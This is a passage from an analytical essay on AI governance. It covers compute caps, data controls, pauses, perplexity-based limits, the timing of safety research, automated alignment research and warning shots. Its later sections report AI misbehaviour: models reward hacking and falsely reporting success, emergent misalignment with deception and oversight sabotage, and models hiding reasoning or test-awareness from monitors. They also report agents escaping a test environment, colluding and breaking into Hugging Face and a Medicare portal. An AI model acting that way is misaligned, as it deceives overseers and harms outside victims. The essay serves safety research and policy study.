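Caps on computing power might also slow AI progress more than Barnett's count suggests, because researchers limited to small training runs could discard a new method that only helps in large ones.

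Caps may also have more effect in future. The compute used to develop new algorithmic innovations has grown about 2.5× a year, excluding those that needed very little. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic discovery in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for it already.

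This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues give three reasons:

- At 3× a year, ordinary progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and governments probably couldn't monitor those and shouldn't try.
- Progress sometimes jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by 7.2×, or about two years of normal progress.
- Someone might find a different kind of AI that needs far less compute.

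The jump could be much larger than they assume. A discovery worth 352×, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the Transformer by 2023, would bring more than five years of normal progress at once, and regulators might get no warning.

Under the draft, governments would ban research that advances general AI but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Inspectors would also permit only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of illegal research.

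Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker now that AI systems do part of the research. They anticipated this problem, and say that if an AI that can automate much of AI development already exists, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which requires more intrusive inspections. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that such an AI is close.

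Critics may also object that a government could misuse its power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think uncontrolled development is worse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence.

A milder measure is to protect companies' secrets. When ideas are scarce, a stolen algorithm can be worth more than a shipment of smuggled chips, so governments might achieve more by protecting AI companies from theft than by tightening export controls. But secrecy also makes compute thresholds harder to set, because regulators who don't know how efficient a company's methods are can't tell how capable a model it trains with 10^25 FLOP could be.

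### When data is the limit

If AI lacks records of how people do most jobs, a compute cap has less effect on how capable it becomes at those jobs. The cap would still have some effect, because companies use compute to generate synthetic data and run practice tasks. But a company with a modest cluster and excellent records of hospital work might build a better AI for hospitals than a company with ten times the chips.

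Governments could then control progress through access to the data. They could decide who may record employees at work, or require AI companies to report which datasets they buy. They could also inspect the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of these tasks, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

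Deployment would also become a point of control. If AI learns a job mainly by doing it, a regulator who decides where AI may work also decides what it can learn. For example, a licence could let an AI system advise doctors but forbid its developer to train on the results until an outside evaluator has checked them.

This works only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer who offers a model through an online service can add safeguards and withdraw access later. Once the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model, and anyone with a few chips can train it further on their own data.

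Controls on data would be harder to enforce than controls on chips. Data is easy to copy, thousands of companies own some of it, and most of it was never meant for AI. Better algorithms would also weaken these controls, just as they weaken compute thresholds. If the amount of data needed to learn a job fell by a factor of three each year, a company that needed records from 1,000 workers today would need them from about 37 after three years. Data controls would therefore work best for skills that few people have and few organizations can record, such as designing advanced chips.

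Pilz and colleagues also note that if one company held most of the high-quality data, it could keep its lead even as compute became cheaper for everyone else. A strict rule on data access might create such a company by accident, because firms that had already collected their data would face less competition.

### Whether a pause leads to a later jump

A common objection to limits on computing power is that they only postpone progress, which then comes faster. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that reaching human-level AI sooner would probably make takeoff slower, because there would be less of a compute overhang. This is Shulman and Sandberg's argument about spare chips, applied to policy. It implies that a pause could be dangerous if chips kept accumulating during it.

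The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Suppose developers stop training larger models for three years. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3× a year, and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year.

| What stops for three years | What keeps accumulating | Growth in the effective compute available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | chips and algorithms | about 970× |
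| Larger training runs and algorithmic research | chips | about 36× |
| Larger training runs and growth in chips | algorithms | about 4× to 27× |
| All of these | very little | about 1× |

In the third row, the low figure applies if discovery depends only on experiments, and the high figure applies if a lack of new chips doesn't slow discovery at all. When hardware is the limit, stopping the growth of chips prevents most of the overhang because research slows down too. When algorithms are the limit, stopping that growth leaves most of the unused ideas in place, so a pause also needs limits on research. When data is the limit, companies would also have to stop collecting records that they could use as soon as the pause ended.

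The first row is probably too high, because companies would have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train larger models on them, though they would still buy some to serve customers. Discovery would probably also slow without large training runs to learn from.

Even a 970× gain would leave AI behind where it would have been without the pause, since three years of growth at 12× a year would have brought 1,728×. The pause would delay each level of capability, but people might then face several levels at once.

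*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. It also points out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, companies that move chips from research to other uses can move them back, and companies that delay releasing their models accumulate unreleased ones.

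Governments can avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limit in steps. A 970-fold increase is about ten doublings, so allowing one doubling every three months would spread it over two and a half years. This only works while they can still enforce the limit. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company might break it, or that someone might steal the unused algorithms and use them at once.

History gives the overhang argument little support. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their earlier trend after a pause and found no clear example. That is only weak reassurance about AI, since few technologies have had their main inputs improve this fast while people were forbidden to use them.

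OpenAI's argument supports slowing the growth of the chip supply as much as it supports continuing to train. Instead, the company roughly tripled its compute budget in 2026. A pause on training alone would probably be followed by fast catch-up. That is a good reason to include chips and research in the pause and to end it gradually, but not to reject a pause altogether.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

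In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of 8, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies to train models whose perplexity falls below some value.

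Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

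They argue that the rules have to be shared because a company that is cautious alone loses ground to competitors. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and they say the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Their proposal doesn't specify a number for the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Earlier in 2026, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). Such a body might check compliance.

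The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP cap is that it doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows 3× a year, a developer who stays under a fixed FLOP cap still gets nine times as much effective compute after two years. A perplexity limit would prevent this, because better algorithms and better pre-training data lower perplexity just as more compute does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

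In Pilz and colleagues' terms, a perplexity limit stops the performance effect but not the access effect. The best models would stop improving at prediction, while the compute needed to match them would keep falling. If that compute fell by a factor of three each year, a tenth of the chips would be enough after 2.1 years. Regulators would then have many more developers to check, and would still need to know who owns chips.

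Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks.

One problem with a perplexity limit is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 149 for o3, whose loss was also about the same. If doubling training compute adds 4.5 points on this version, as it does on the public one, o1's gain over GPT-4o was worth about 11 times as much compute, and o3's about 30 times. A perplexity limit would have missed both gains. It would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5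 had the lower loss, even though it scored only 137.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that a model's loss gets worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might not be able to tell whether a new way of splitting text into tokens was meant to improve the model or to get round the limit.

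He also worries that if companies can't improve pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. They could also spend the time looking for better training methods, as Lorica notes, and build up an algorithmic overhang.

Larsen and colleagues share most of these concerns. They think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then probably build even more capable systems without breaking the limit. They still support the proposal because it would set a standard that companies could improve later, and they would support it more strongly if it also restricted research on pre-training algorithms.

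A perplexity limit would therefore restrain a developer whose gains come from bigger training runs, better network designs or better web text, but it would do little to restrain one whose models improve through practice tasks or experience on the job. AI would mostly progress in that second way if data on real work were the bottleneck.

Kaplan suggests tracking perplexity along with how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The speed-up is the most direct measure of the feedback loop that makes the limits urgent, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check, because they would need the confidential records that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

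## When to do safety research, and which kind

Extra time before AI becomes dangerous helps only if safety researchers use it for the right work. Some of that work has to start years ahead, but some achieves little until researchers can study the systems they are worried about.

### Early work and late work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) set out the main considerations. The case for waiting is that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one danger from AI may find that a different danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

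Four considerations favour early work:

- A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, because less effort goes into the wrong approach.
- People who learn a skill early can use it for longer.
- Early recruits recruit others. Ord guessed that an hour spent building up a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Some research is serial, meaning that each stage needs the results of the one before. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

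Ord was least sure about serial research, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He advised recruiting, training and choosing a direction first, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. But he was writing when surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and on that schedule, recruitment that takes a decade to produce results would come too late.

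Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added that uncertainty about the date is itself a reason to do some direct research early. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra researcher makes more difference. He turned this into a simple model:

1. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it.
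2. An extra unit of work therefore adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before the deadline.
3. That chance has to be multiplied by p, the probability that AI arrives in the period in question, and by n, how relevant today's work will be when it does.

The value of work aimed at early arrival, compared with work aimed at late arrival, is then:

(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

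Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, counting the next 20 years as early and the following 50 as late. Their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase decades later. Only the amount of past work matters in this model, and the median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work aimed at late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Neither result is firm, because there were so few guesses and some were twenty times as high as others.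 Forecasts have also changed a lot since 2015. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians still held, the ratio would be 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, and both would favour preparing for early arrival.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked the same question about money. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when the actual rate was at most about 3%. With the values they thought most likely, their equation for research is:

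yearly change in research = (yearly spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × existing research

The exponent of 0.3 means that a late rush of spending produces little extra research. If funders save ten years' budget and spend it all in one year, they get about two ordinary years' worth of research (10^0.3 ≈ 2). These inputs are Cook's guesses. He says he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes only that long.

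Even so, holding some money in reserve helps. If funders get a clear warning and can spend 10% of their money in the last six months, the chance of success in the model rises by 36%. If they can spend 20% over the last year, it rises by 56%. The last term in the equation accounts for research going out of date. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. At those rates, research loses half its value every 4 to 16 years.

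### A programme that takes four years

Suppose a team wants a reliable way to find hidden faults in AI models, and needs four stages of a year each:

1. Build test models with known faults and agree on how to measure success.
2. Develop a method that finds the faults.
3. Try to defeat the method, and repair it.
4. Build the method into the training of a leading model and confirm that it works there.

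Each stage of the safety research needs the results of the previous one, so adding staff won't speed it up. The team has to finish before AI far exceeds human ability.

If going from human-level to far superhuman AI takes one year, the team must finish three of its four years of work before human-level AI exists. If it takes five years, the team could start the whole programme a year after human-level AI arrives. AI that speeds up the team's work would relax both deadlines.

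| Speed of the work once human-level AI helps | One-year passage: work to finish beforehand | Five-year passage: latest possible start |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 years | 1 year after human-level AI |
| 2× | 2 years | 3 years after |
| 4× | none | 4 years after |

These are the latest possible dates, but a sensible team would start much earlier because a stage may fail and AI may be dangerous well before it is far superhuman. If the team works at ordinary speed and needs its method halfway through the passage, it must finish three and a half years of work before a one-year passage begins, or one and a half years of work before a five-year one.

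If the passage will take one year, the team needs its measure of success, its test models and a method that has survived serious attempts to defeat it before the passage begins. Only the last stage has to wait, because it requires the leading model. If the passage will take five years, the team could wait to develop the method until it has human-level systems to study. Before then, it could concentrate on training people and reaching agreements with AI companies on access to their models.

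A pause would lengthen the passage, which is when researchers have the most to study. Bostrom (2026) concludes that it would often be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In the example, a one-year pause would cut the preparation for a one-year passage from three years to two. But Bostrom judges the timing by the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die during a long delay. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

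### When algorithms are the limit

If AI takes over research on today's kinds of models and progress accelerates, safety researchers may have little time, but current models will still be a fair guide to future ones. If progress depends on a new learning algorithm, as Steven Byrnes expects, their work may also turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI.

Suppose the team has finished three stages on language models when a different kind of AI appears, and the transition to it takes a year. The team's measure of success might still apply, but its method for finding faults might not. The team would then have one year to do three years of work.

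Early safety research is therefore more likely to stay useful if it doesn't depend on how a model works inside. Tests of a system's behavior, limits on what it can access, and security against theft would all be useful with a new architecture, as would researchers who can switch to it quickly. Cotton-Barratt reasoned similarly when he applied for research funding. According to *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), he didn't expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the time, and saw this as a possible reason to build up the field's long-term capabilities.

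Ordinary progress can also make a safety method obsolete. Many developers monitor their models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This kind of monitoring may lose much of its value within a few model generations, sooner than the half-life of 4 to 16 years that Cook and Corlouer's guess implies.

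Research that would suit any architecture easily becomes too vague to test. Ord accepted that the field needs some specific research early on, to find out which problems are real and to win other scientists' respect. A reasonable compromise is to develop general methods but try them on several existing kinds of models. A method that works on only one kind is unlikely to keep working if the architecture changes.

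### When hardware is the limit

If chips are scarce, AI is more likely to improve through larger versions of familiar systems, so research on today's models will be useful for longer. Safety researchers can also see new data centres coming, so they can leave more of their work until late, when it will be better informed. In Cook and Corlouer's model, at medium difficulty, funders should spend about 30% of their capital a year if they expect AGI around 2030, but about 10% if they expect it around 2050.

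The disadvantage is that safety teams need the same scarce chips as everyone else. They can still run small experiments, which need little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, so the roughly 150 attempts for each kind of bad behaviour would take about 75 chip-hours, or about three days on a single chip.

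Testing whether a result holds for a leading model takes much more compute than testing it on small models, but it can't be skipped. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes methods that did extremely well on small models in early 2026. When the researchers tried one of them on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Tests on that scale compete with capability research for chips, and the competition is hardest when each experiment is most valuable to the company. A safety team would do better to get a guaranteed share of the chips before a shortage than to bargain for each experiment during one.

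Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved towards work on present systems. For years its main aim was to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He mentions the decline of written reasoning and the need to investigate real incidents in which models have attacked other people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

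Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of such work by the team in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, so the description has to contain information about them. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey says that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and use methods that directly examine a model's internal activity.

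Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If AI that can do most AI research is a year or two away, both teams are probably right, because a complete explanation of neural networks looks like serial research of unknown length and would come too late. If a shortage of chips makes takeoff last a decade, the field may regret having stopped working on one. Anthropic's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize. But by Cotton-Barratt's argument about neglected work, an extra researcher elsewhere who works on the long-term problem is now worth more, because two leading teams are turning to the near term.

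### When data is the limit

AI companies that run short of human examples rely more on reinforcement learning, which makes mistakes in the automatic scoring of practice tasks more dangerous. A model is reward hacking when it gets the reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. If 1% of a company's 10,000 practice tasks can be cheated and the model attempts each one 1,000 times, it has 100,000 opportunities to learn that cheating is rewarded.

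Models cheat most when they can't succeed honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

The larger worry is that a model that learns to cheat on practice tasks will also behave badly elsewhere. Researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the same effect in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat programming tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, this model became more deceptive about its use of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both tendencies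 declined in a comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat.

Yet every model in that comparison scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. The bad behaviour had spread to related situations, but not to the broad hostility that the main test measures. This is somewhat reassuring about how far the effect goes, but a developer who had run only the main test would have missed the problem. The researchers found another possible sign in versions of GPT-4o that they had trained to cheat, where an internal feature they linked to emergent misalignment was more active than in ordinary models.

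If data is the limit, safety researchers should give priority to the scores and tasks that models learn from. They can look for practice tasks that reward cheating, test whether a scoring program can be fooled, and check what a model has learned using tests it never trained on. Chen and colleagues' experiment illustrates good scoring. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and each agent's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests from different sources, so a zero on any test made the whole score zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53%, but it scored zero under this rule. When the agents had only one test to optimize, their methods didn't carry over to new situations.

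Most of this work can start now, because companies already train their models this way. It would still be useful if chips or ideas turned out to be the limit, since developers would probably use reinforcement learning anyway. Research on AI that learns from real jobs has to wait. Such an AI might be scored on a customer's rating or a year's sales, and researchers can't study how models exploit these measures until companies train on them.

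### Handing the research to AI

Many plans for a fast takeoff depend on AI doing most of the safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that automating this work is extremely important and has a real chance of succeeding, but could fail in many ways.

How much AI speeds up safety research matters less than how that speed-up compares with the one in capability research. Suppose reaching far superhuman AI would take human researchers five years, but AI shortens this to one, and a safety team has a programme that would take four years at human speed. If AI also makes safety research five times as fast, the team can do five years' worth of work in that year and complete its programme. If safety research becomes only twice as fast, the team gets through two years' worth, which is half the programme.

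Recent experiments show AI can do some safety research very well. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

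The agents' best method also worked on problems it wasn't designed for, though less reliably. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best method lowered performance on code. The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

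Chen and colleagues went further in August 2026, using agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

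The study acknowledges that this contest favoured the agents. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the best of 150 attempts will look good partly through luck. Agents that started from a researcher's idea also did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is more telling. In another trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the retrained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten behaviours. So applying such methods to leading models may be getting easier, at least for faults that a test can measure.

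In both studies, people had already decided what to measure. Anthropic says that the problem it chose was unusually easy to automate because it had one objective score, and that alignment research involves vague problems more often than capability research does. Wen and colleagues conclude that the scarce skill is now designing good tests, because AI can supply and try out the ideas.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this difference could make the plan fail even if the AI researchers have no hidden aims. Somebody eventually has to judge whether the next model is safe to use, and must rely on indirect evidence because nobody can give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm as a test. They argue that human approval is an unreliable guide to whether such judgements are right, and that AI trained to win approval will tend to make the mistakes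 that people overlook. AI also makes mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to check for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

A numerical example illustrates their point about combining evidence. Suppose people initially think a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be secretly working against them. Ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety rise to 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, they provide no more evidence than one study. The odds are then at best 2 to 1, and the chance that the model is dangerous is at least 33% instead of about 0.1%. Copies of the same AI are more likely than different people to share an assumption, and they would produce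 far more papers to read.

A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that capability research is inherently easier to automate than safety research. Capability developers can ultimately measure their progress by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces, and they can retry after a failure. Safety researchers have only fallible human judgement to check their work, and one wrong conclusion could have permanent consequences.

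No published experiment has directly compared how much AI speeds up capability research and safety research, but a rough calculation shows how a gap could arise. Suppose that nine tenths of capability research and three quarters of safety research are easy to check, and that AI does the easily checked part ten times as fast and the rest no faster. Capability research then becomes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 3.1 times as fast. Capability progress that would have taken five years takes a little over eleven months, and the safety team does just under three years' worth of work in that time. The team would have to complete the first year of its four-year programme beforehand.

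In that first year, the team builds test models and decides how to measure success, and AI agents need both before they can be useful. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar research that people could do now. They would have AI continue finished research projects whose results it hasn't seen, and compare its conclusions with the real ones. They would also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether another team can find them with AI help.

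The prospects for using AI to do safety research depend on what limits AI progress. If algorithms are the limit and AI starts doing the research itself, AI labour will be plentiful, but time and people able to review the results will be scarce. If chips are the limit, every AI doing safety research uses computing power that could have gone to something else, but people have longer to check its work. The plan is weakest if data is the limit. AI would then improve fastest at tasks with clear scores, such as writing training code, and slowest at judgements with few good examples to learn from, such as whether a new model is safe. People would still have to judge safety themselves while capability research sped up.

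## How likely warning shots are in each case

Some people expect companies and governments to take dangerous AI seriously only after something goes wrong. An incident can work as a warning shot only if it happens while there is still time to respond, people outside the company involved learn of it, and it changes what companies or governments do. Whether hardware, algorithms or data limit AI progress affects all three conditions.

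### A simple model

The expected number of incidents that come early enough is:

expected incidents = a × N × T

Here a is the number of serious incidents per AI system per year and N is the number of systems running. T is the number of years between AI becoming able to do visible harm and becoming able to do irreversible harm.

The end of that interval is hard to date. A workable definition comes from a discussion of a note by Greenblatt and Mallen on AI that could take over from humans. The interval ends when AI is so capable that nothing human institutions could plausibly do within a few months would prevent a takeover. After that, even a frightening incident would come too late to help prevent one.

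Suppose outsiders learn of a share v of the incidents, and a share d of those incidents change decisions. The expected number of warning shots is then W = a × N × T × v × d. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−W).

The table uses invented numbers, with one serious incident a year for every million systems.

| Limiting input | Systems running | Interval | Expected incidents | Share outsiders see | Share of those that change decisions | Chance of at least one warning shot |
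|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 million | 5 years | 10 | 80% | 5% | 33% |
| Algorithms | 2 million | 6 months | 1 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Data | 20 million | 5 years | 100 | 80% | 1% | 55% |

The chance of a warning shot is tiny when algorithms are the limit, because the interval is short and outsiders see little of what happens in it. The chance is highest when data is the limit, at 55%, but that figure depends heavily on the incidents being independent. A government that has ignored 50 incidents will probably ignore the next one. Suppose it is equally likely that governments respond to 2% of visible incidents or to none. The average response rate is still 1%, but the chance of a warning shot falls to 40%, and no number of extra incidents could raise it above 50%.

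### Early signs from chip factories

If AI needs many more chips before it becomes dangerous, incidents could happen over a period of years, and people would see AI's economic power early. Greenblatt and Mallen describe a world in which developers first have to use AI to expand chip production to more than ten times its existing trend. AI would then be doing important work throughout the chip industry, so governments could hardly dismiss an incident as a problem with an unimportant technology.

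But they doubt that developers will need such an expansion. Assuming that AI which outperforms top human experts arrives before 2040, they estimate a 75% chance that developers could build takeover-capable AI without the expansion, and about a 60% chance that they will. One reader objected that chips, algorithms and spending have always grown together, and saw no reason for algorithms to pull ahead at that point. The reply gave roughly even odds that AI could keep accelerating its own software progress on a fixed stock of chips.

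Even a large expansion of AI chip production could begin quietly. When Greenblatt and Mallen wrote, AI chips took up about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production. Switching the rest from phones and other products to AI chips would produce nearly seven times as many AI chips without any new factories. Greenblatt and Mallen are unsure whether a threefold expansion would alarm people.

### Accidents inside a lab

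If algorithms limit AI progress, the interval may last only months, and the company that built the most capable systems may use them during that time for its own research. A serious incident might then be an agent secretly altering the training of the next model. Only the company's staff could discover this, and they might have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose it.

Many incidents could happen even in the short interval, because a company could run millions of copies at once and give them more access to its computers than any customer would. There might still be no warning.

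Earlier incidents might not help much either. If a new learning algorithm replaces language models, people who have spent years watching language models fail may expect the new systems to fail in the same ways.

### Many small accidents

When data limits AI progress, companies have to deploy AI widely so it can learn from real work, and customers see its mistakes. Most of these mistakes would show what AI is bad at. If an agent loses a hospital's appointments, people will conclude that AI is clumsy, and the obvious remedy is a rule about hospital scheduling. But the same model might already be far better than people at breaking into computers, since progress could be fastest in work that is easy to check.

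People get used to accidents. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) gives eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and want to restrain AI as a result, and a good policy response must already be available.

Cyberattacks show that an incident's technical seriousness has little effect on how much attention it gets. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems. But the company stopped pumping fuel, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

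A vivid disaster could still fail to meet other criteria. If someone used AI to design a pandemic virus, investigators might never establish that AI had helped, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines. After a cyberattack, companies may buy AI to defend themselves. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. Its analysis relies on judgements about hypothetical events, but the incidents of 2026 offer a partial test.

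### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been learning how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

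A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

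Both break-ins came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, so N has to include systems that no customer uses. Agents inside a lab can still harm outsiders if they can reach the internet, so the algorithm-limited case is somewhat less bleak than it looks in the table.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If two billion runs produced all 19 published cases, the rate would be about one case per 100 million runs. A company could easily miss a fault that rare in ordinary testing and still have several incidents a year. The true rate may be higher, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases the company missed or didn't publish.

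Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack quickly because it had an outside victim. According to Lawfare, Hugging Face described the attack publicly about five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI's own computers had also been compromised by then, but the independent investigation didn't cover that part of the incident. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, published by Tech Policy Press, the consumer group Public Citizen complains that the public still doesn't know what happened between when Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and when OpenAI discovered the activity in its own systems.

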